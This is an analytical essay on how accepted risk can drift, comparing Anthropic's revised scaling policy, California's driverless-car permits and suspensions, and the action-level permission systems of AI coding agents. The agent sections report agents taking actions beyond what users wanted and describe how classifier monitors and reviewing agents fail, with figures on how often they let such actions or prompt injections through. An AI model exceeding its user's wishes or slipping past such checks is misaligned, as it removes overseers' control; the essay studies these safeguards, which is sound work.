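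Suppose that in a given year a careful company's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of two rivals' models has a 3 per cent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6.9 per cent. If the careful company withdraws its model and nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 5.9 per cent. But the benefit shrinks if customers and researchers then move to the rivals, who grow faster and become riskier. Once each rival's risk reaches 3.5 per cent, the total is back to about 6.9 per cent, so the pause no longer reduces it.

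The argument therefore depends on how much riskier rivals would become, which nobody has measured. An increase of half a percentage point each would be enough in this example, but a short pause might not raise their risk even that much. A pause could also reduce rivals' risk if it convinced governments that the danger was serious. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning of this kind, and that a report admitting high risk while the company carries on would not have the same effect.

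Every rival can use the same argument, too. If all three companies reason this way, none of them pauses and the risk stays at 6.9 per cent, even if each would prefer that they all stopped. Anthropic's answer is to make some promises that depend on what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
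| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, so Anthropic doesn't have to delay in that case. OpenAI's clause on rival releases lets it lower a high standard, while Anthropic now starts from a lower one and raises it if others do better.

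The policy does guard against the gradual rise in accepted risk that comes with judging models by their marginal risk. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model's risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive cannot approve it without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors.

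### Does a costly threshold go undeclared?

Anthropic's second argument was that the old policy discouraged honest assessments of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. It therefore had a reason to keep finding that the threshold had not quite been reached, which would mislead the public about the risk.

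The history fits this argument fairly well. Anthropic declared ASL-3 while still unsure whether it was needed, when it was able to put the safeguards in place. By contrast, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, even though it could not confidently rule this out. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage, which covered part of what the threshold would have required.

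The burden of declaring that a threshold has been met seems to be only part of the problem, since version 3.0 reduced that burden without solving it. The automated-research threshold can now be met in two ways. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole meets it if AI progress is, or is expected to be, double what it would otherwise be, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

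Anthropic illustrates the doubling with "effective" scale, which combines computing power and better algorithms. If each normally improves threefold a year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year. At twice that pace, it grows as much in one year as it normally would in two, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Version 3.4 narrowed this test in July 2026. If computing power stops growing for a year while AI tools raise the improvement in algorithms from threefold to ninefold, total growth is still ninefold, so the threshold is not met, even though algorithms are improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic argued that such progress might continue at the same rate instead of running away, and that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic's published explanation is reasonable, but the company had already rewritten the threshold in April, and it is hard for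 outsiders to hold a company to a threshold that changes every few months.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

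In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. In a filing on 10 November (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, but still did not think its newest released model met the threshold by itself.

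Anthropic therefore did declare the threshold met, nine days before it sold shares to the public, when misleading investors could have had legal consequences. But it took about three months to move from "not yet" to "met", even though the consequences of declaring had become less burdensome. Some of that delay may reflect real uncertainty. Under the standard Anthropic used for ASL-3, though, its private admission in August that it might be above 2 would have been enough to declare the threshold met.

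An outside body could make the declaration instead, since it would not bear the consequences. METR came close to filling this role, but the public could check little of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

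### How binding was the pause?

Critics of version 3.0 say that Anthropic broke a promise, while its defenders say that the promise was always conditional. The wording of earlier versions partly supports both views. Version 2.2 used the words "public commitment", and the changelog for version 2.0 also referred to a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point to a footnote that worked as an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

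By 2024 the promise was already conditional on rivals, and version 3.0 made this much more obvious. Many people had nonetheless understood it as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, called the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in the new version. Anthropic could also amend the policy at any time with its board's approval. A promise of this kind can still discourage a company from breaking it, because the company has to do so in public and answer for it, as Anthropic did in February.

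Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive. They thought a pause had always been unlikely, and preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They also valued the new reports, especially those on models that the public cannot use. They worried mainly that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk, and that other companies would weaken their rules without becoming more open. They argued that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

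They also pointed out that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for laws that bind everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since done so. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress across the industry. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would block companies from training or releasing models above certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. These laws would be close to the rule Anthropic had dropped, but would also apply to its rivals.

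### The delay of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the decision to drop the commitment to pause, and accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates.

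On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic wanted better alignment, meaning that the model would reliably behave as intended, and better protection against theft of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said it would last longer if safety had not improved enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

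At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on new capabilities to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research into stronger ones.

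This is evidence that a company can stay cautious after it drops a rule. None of Anthropic's promises about competitors clearly applied, so it probably could have started training on time without breaking its policy. Amodei also argued that six weeks is a substantial loss when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But the delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous abilities, because research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that it would delay them by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The 14-day wait looked more useful, because it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies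 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered even this hopelessly small. He supposed that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the most dangerous abilities, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic gave up much. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. No public information rules this out. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, and although other news may have contributed, the announcement evidently did not put investors off.

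The old rule would probably have required more of Anthropic. The acceleration threshold that Anthropic declared in November closely resembles the higher research threshold in version 2.2, which required security strong enough to resist theft by states. Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, stop, or openly invoke its escape clause. Now Anthropic decides in January whether it has done enough, and it has not published a standard that anyone else could use to judge.

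The delay also weakens the collective action argument a little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet Anthropic held back for six weeks without waiting for its rivals. The argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one. Anthropic could, for example, have promised in advance to stop for up to two months whenever a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready.

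### Other developers' thresholds

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes "critical capability levels" and recommends a level of security for each, but it already said that these measures would protect society only if other companies took similar ones. Under its own 2025 framework, Meta starts from an outcome, such as a biological attack, and assesses whether a model would uniquely make it possible. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. The threshold therefore depends on marginal risk, because a model that adds nothing to what rivals offer would not meet it. Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks. OpenAI had not changed its thresholds by September 2026, and it is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or the others have loosened theirs since February.

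### Has Anthropic normalised the risk?

Version 3.0 meets the first two conditions for normalisation. Anthropic may now go ahead with a model whose risk it considers too high, which its earlier policy allowed only under the escape clause. It justified the change mainly by citing the conduct of rivals and the disadvantage of acting alone. It also cited the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities, but this is a reason to doubt the tests, not to think that the models are safer. The change was therefore not a justified revision.

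The third condition is not met, at least for now, so the change is better described as openly dropping a promise than as normalisation. The old standard remains in the industry recommendations, and Anthropic must report whether it meets them. NASA stopped comparing O-ring damage with the original design, but readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports can still see how far the company is from what it believes would be safe. Anthropic also publishes every version of the policy and has tightened parts of it since February.

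The removal of the entry-level research threshold comes closer. Anthropic dropped it just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it, and none of the recommendations use the same threshold. Version 3.4 says an earlier or more easily measured threshold might be sensible, but Anthropic has not added one.

Anthropic can rewrite the recommendations themselves by the same procedure as the rest of the policy. If it lowered the recommended level of security because no company had managed to reach it, the old standard would disappear, and there would be a strong case for calling this normalisation.

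## Driverless cars in California: permits widened and withdrawn

A driverless-car company in California starts with a narrow permit and must qualify for wider ones. Its cars cover millions of miles on public roads, where crashes are common enough to count, so regulators have much better evidence about the cars' risk than anyone has about the risk of the catastrophes that worry AI developers. Regulators have also withdrawn permission. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its driverless permits in October 2023, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, lost the use of California's freeways in November 2026.

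### The ladder of permits

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. It has three main steps for light vehicles, with requirements that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises:

| Permit | What the company may do | Test miles it needs first |
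|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Run cars on public roads with a trained person ready to take over | None |
| Driverless testing | Run cars with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 with a safety driver |
| Deployment | Offer the cars for public use | 50,000 more without one |

The company must also prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. To carry passengers, it needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission's pilot permits allow only free rides, while its deployment permits allow fares. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's latest rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

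A DMV permit covers only the conditions that the company has designed its cars to handle, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. A company can therefore have permission to run driverless cars on city streets but not on freeways.

Fifty thousand miles of driving is not much evidence that a car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers where it operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car with the same crash rate would have an 83 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with three times that rate would still have a 57 per cent chance. The requirement can expose a car that is plainly unfit, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case to detect less obvious problems.

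The DMV adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026, and most of the changes tightened requirements. Police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and must order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. They must also report miles driven, system failures and hard braking. The rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving in bad weather without suspending its permit.

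The main loosening was for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which California had barred even from testing. The DMV presented the new rules partly as support for a growing industry, which is not evidence that driverless trucks are safe. But trucks have to start at the first stage and complete 500,000 miles at each stage, so the state will gather evidence before it lets the public rely on them. The DMV also dropped its plan to require special permits for remote assistants, though it kept the requirement for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

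### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. The television station KEYT reported that Cruise denied withholding anything and said it had shared the full video from the start.

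On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It found that the cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The company kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, which is the lowest permit level (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

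To regain its permits, Cruise had to convince the DMV that it had fixed the problems that led to the suspension. The DMV set no deadline for this and no fixed length for the suspension. Within days, Cruise also stopped driverless operations in other states, saying publicly that it needed to rebuild trust (Fortune, 2023). It never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

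Regulators had widened Cruise's permission to operate in San Francisco only that summer, so the reversal was quick compared with most government decisions. But the suspension came 22 days after the crash, partly because the DMV did not at first know what had happened. A system that relies on incident reports works well only if the reports are complete, and the DMV found out about this omission because another agency knew more than it did.

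### Waymo's ban from the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and that month the company paused freeway rides nationwide. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo told federal regulators in a June recall report that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo updated its software and returned to the freeways in late July.

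The updates did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the department saw an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, KQED, 2026). The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It kept running on city streets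 and could still test on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

To return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV will review the evidence and keep the ban if problems remain. As with Cruise, the DMV has set no date for a decision.

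Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that no cars collided. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is less convincing because three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one may well be present in all of them.

### What Waymo's safety figures measure

The ban came while Waymo was reporting very good safety figures. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compared their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

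| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Waymo counted every injury crash its cars were in, regardless of fault.

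The figures for human drivers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven by ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

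But the figures don't cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. They also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as driving into a work zone without hitting anyone. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so Waymo's cars could beat this average and still be worse than a careful, sober driver. Finally, the total combines many versions of the software.

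Independent researchers have broadly confirmed the results for ordinary crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reported 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

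The institute had to use mileage figures that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies do not disclose theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The institute also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records from the federal crash database. It concluded that the system would not be good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars became much more common. California's new mileage reporting requirement should help within the state.

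*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviews Waymo's reports on 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, it was nearly always by being too cautious, for example by stopping in a bad place. In October 2025, a car that Waymo had not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto Route 101 and stopped in a traffic lane. Two other vehicles collided as one tried to get around it, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Driving into a construction zone is a mistake of too little caution, which is another reason not to judge freeway driving by the record on city streets.

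### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries because human drivers seldom cause them in any given mile. In 2016, RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no more deadly than people. It used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation follows the same rule of three as the one for the shuttle's 24 safe flights:

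miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A driverless fleet would have to cover 250 million miles without a death to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This distance is based on the 2024 national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

Waymo's cars had driven just under 275 million miles by the end of June. They had been adding about 17 million a month, so they must have passed 275 million in July and have probably now driven more than 350 million. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* describes two of these crashes. In one, a reckless driver hit a line of stationary cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way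 to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then killed the rider. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

The number of miles needed depends heavily on how many of these deaths count:

| Deaths counted | Miles needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
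| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo has met the standard if none of the three deaths count, but has driven only about half the necessary distance if they all do. Counting none is too generous, because the human rate includes deaths in which a driver was blameless. Counting all three in full is too harsh, because the national rate counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, while most of Waymo's evidence comes from city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

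Proving that driverless cars are somewhat safer than people takes much longer than proving that they are no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement in the death rate would take 5 billion miles, or more than 24 years at 17 million miles a month. The paper argues that RAND's method is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes, and proposes another for fleets with ten or fewer such crashes. A larger improvement would also take less time to demonstrate. Still, Zipper's claim in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) is reasonable for deaths, although the evidence on injuries is now strong.

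### Is California a counterexample?

California's loosening of restrictions on Waymo on city streets is a nearly ideal example of a justified change. Regulators gave the company more freedom in stages, its injury rate stayed far below that of human drivers, and outsiders could check much of the evidence.

The freeway ban is even better evidence against the worry about normalised risk. The DMV treated repeated near misses in construction zones as a reason to withdraw permission, even though nobody had been hurt, whereas NASA took each safe return of the shuttle as a sign that damaged O-rings were acceptable. After the IIHS study came out, Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety agencies, said regulators should judge these cars on millions of miles of data and not overreact to a single viral video. His advice is sensible for city streets,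 but it is not a reason to oppose the ban, because the millions of miles were not on freeways and the DMV was responding to a pattern of failures.

The first of two main reasons for doubt is that evidence from one kind of road does not transfer fully to another. If a twentieth of Waymo's 271 million miles had been on freeways, without a single death, those 14 million miles could only rule out a death rate more than 20 times the human average. Each time the DMV allows a new road type or climate, it starts with little direct evidence about the worst accidents there, however good the company's overall record.

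The second is that Waymo keeps changing the software. If it released a major update every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 11, so a serious decline would probably be noticeable within weeks. But no version would drive nearly far enough to reveal a higher risk of death. Waymo says it assesses each release before putting it on the road, and that its good record shows the assessment works. This is reasonable for common crashes but may not hold for less common situations. When Waymo returned to freeways in July, it believed it had dealt with construction zones, but its cars were driving into them again by November.

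It is unclear how much evidence the DMV demanded before that return. If it mostly accepted Waymo's account of the software changes, it made the kind of mistake that leads to normalisation, although it corrected the mistake within four months. The next decision on restoring access will be a better test. A few months without incident would prove little, since cars may drive long distances without meeting a closure. Counting the closures they meet would be more useful, and Waymo can do this in tests with safety drivers. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 closures in a row without an error to show that its cars mishandle fewer than 1 in 100. If the DMV set such a threshold in advance and published the results, outsiders could tell whether it had restored access because the cars had improved or because people had stopped paying attention.

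## AI agents: risk tiers applied to each action while the system runs

Companies that build AI agents assign risk tiers to individual actions as well as to whole systems. An agent that writes software can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Most are harmless, such as opening a file, but a few could delete a customer database. The program that runs the agent therefore classifies each action just before it happens. It allows some outright, allows others after an automatic check, refers some to a person and blocks the rest. An agent's permissions can change from one command to the next, whereas California took days or weeks to withdraw permission from driverless cars.

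### How Claude Code sorts an action

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for letting its Claude models write and run programs on a user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked the user before most commands by default. It now normally starts in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which the program checks an action, and the first step that applies decides the matter:

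1. The program looks for a rule written by the user or employer, which can allow the action, block it or refer it to a person.
2. It allows actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder, apart from certain protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most commands to the operating system and most network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer way.

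Anthropic points out that the program, not the model, enforces the written rules, so an agent that misreads its instructions cannot give itself more access. The classifier's decisions are less certain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision.

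The slower second check makes auto mode much less annoying but somewhat less safe. Across 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, adding it to the quick filter cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But across 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share allowed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true share allowed with both checks could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

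### How context changes the class of an action

The same kind of command can be routine or dangerous, depending on what it touches and what the user has asked for. These are some of Claude Code's default rules:

| What matters | Normally allowed | Normally blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The data and where it goes | Sending new code to the project's own online store | Sending code from a private store to a public one |
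| Whether anyone can undo it | Editing a file in the project folder | Permanently destroying a file that existed before the session |
| How far it reaches | Deleting a job that Claude started in this session | A deletion that also catches other people's jobs |
| What the user said | Overwriting a shared version of the code that the user named | The same overwrite when the user only asked Claude to "clean up" |

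Users can also tighten the rules during a session. If someone tells Claude not to publish anything yet, the classifier blocks publishing even where the default rules allow it. But the classifier finds such instructions by rereading the conversation at each check, so the block may be lost if a long session drops the message that contained the instruction. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule. An approval normally covers a single action, so permission to delete one folder does not extend to another.

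An agent's earlier blocked actions also affect whether it can keep working on its own. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stops work after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Action-level tiers, unlike the EU AI Act's test of intended purpose, do not require anyone to predict everything an agent might do. But someone still has to judge the whole task, because a series of individually acceptable steps can produce a result the user would have refused.

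### A different reviewer for the same actions

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit some of them and run commands. It needs approval for anything that reaches outside. Since April 2026, users have been able to hand these approvals to a second AI agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* accurately describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the same actions still need approval. But the swap loosens the duties because the approval no longer has to come from a person.

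With automatic review, agents ask users for approval much less often. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have been asked about all 720.

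In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent stopped 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which Codex went too far. It also stopped 99.3 per cent of those involving the main kinds of prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to take over an agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewing agent does not guarantee security and was not built to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims.

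According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewing agent may approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. This respects the user's choice, but the action is no less dangerous to anyone else it affects.

### Earned trust and approval fatigue

People approve almost all permission requests from Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers first put the figure at 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if only three were bad. Judging how careful people are requires knowing how they respond to the dangerous requests.

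Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request for approval with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier had allowed.

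The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But their attention also faded during the session, and they went from refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is the clearest sign of approval fatigue, because the agent had not become safer.

Trust is earned when people give an agent more freedom because it has worked well, and would still stop it if it tried something dangerous. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy contains some evidence of this. Blockchain News reported that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share passed 40 per cent after 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for new users. Digital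 Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes people who stop checking every step but intervene when something looks unusual.

Other explanations fit these figures as well. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that manual approval was the default, so some users may only have been setting up the product as they liked it. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product long before their 750th session. An agent that runs for longer also gives its user more chances to interrupt. Even when the user is watchful, interrupting an agent is a weaker safeguard than approving its actions in advance, because the agent may already have done something irreversible.

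Users' settings look more like a result of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active users had written a standing permission broad enough to cover almost any command, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Many of those rejections were probably about design rather than safety, but they suggest that people read requests when there are few of them and each one matters.

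### Was the new default justified?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team customers on 14 August 2026, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. It cites the tester study and two other comparisons in support of these decisions.

One comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

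The other was a test of prompt injection by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. It tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If repeated attempts at the same attack tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials than 720, and rules out only a success rate above about 4 per cent. The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09 per cent of the attacks without that check.

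For people who had stopped reading the requests, the change looks like a justified revision. Anthropic offered evidence that the risk was better controlled, and the gap in the tester study is too wide to dismiss easily. But Anthropic sells the product, so outsiders would need to repeat the study to settle the matter.

Anthropic's choice of comparison is more troubling. The company asked whether auto mode was as safe as an average user clicking through approval requests, although those requests were meant to make someone think about each action. Its engineers had conceded earlier that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a person who reviews every action carefully. Review had become less careful in practice, and Anthropic then used that weaker review as its standard. It could also have tested a system that refers far fewer actions to people and makes each request worth reading.

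Users can still return to manual approval, their written prohibitions apply in every mode, and Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. The change would count as normalisation if that advice were gradually abandoned because nothing had gone wrong.

### Rehberger's warning

In a December 2025 essay, Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's theory of normalised deviance to the AI industry. He argued that companies treat language models' output as reliable and let it trigger actions with real consequences, although they know it is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what the model reads. Usually nothing bad happens, so they relax further or remove the human check. In his words, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

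In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quoted the essay at length and shared its concern. He had wondered for some time whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal, but Anthropic's tests would provide much of the evidence for one. The company plants dangerous commands and pays outsiders to attack its product, so it is not relying on a lack of past incidents as evidence of safety. It has also tightened some rules by barring the classifier from approving certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service.

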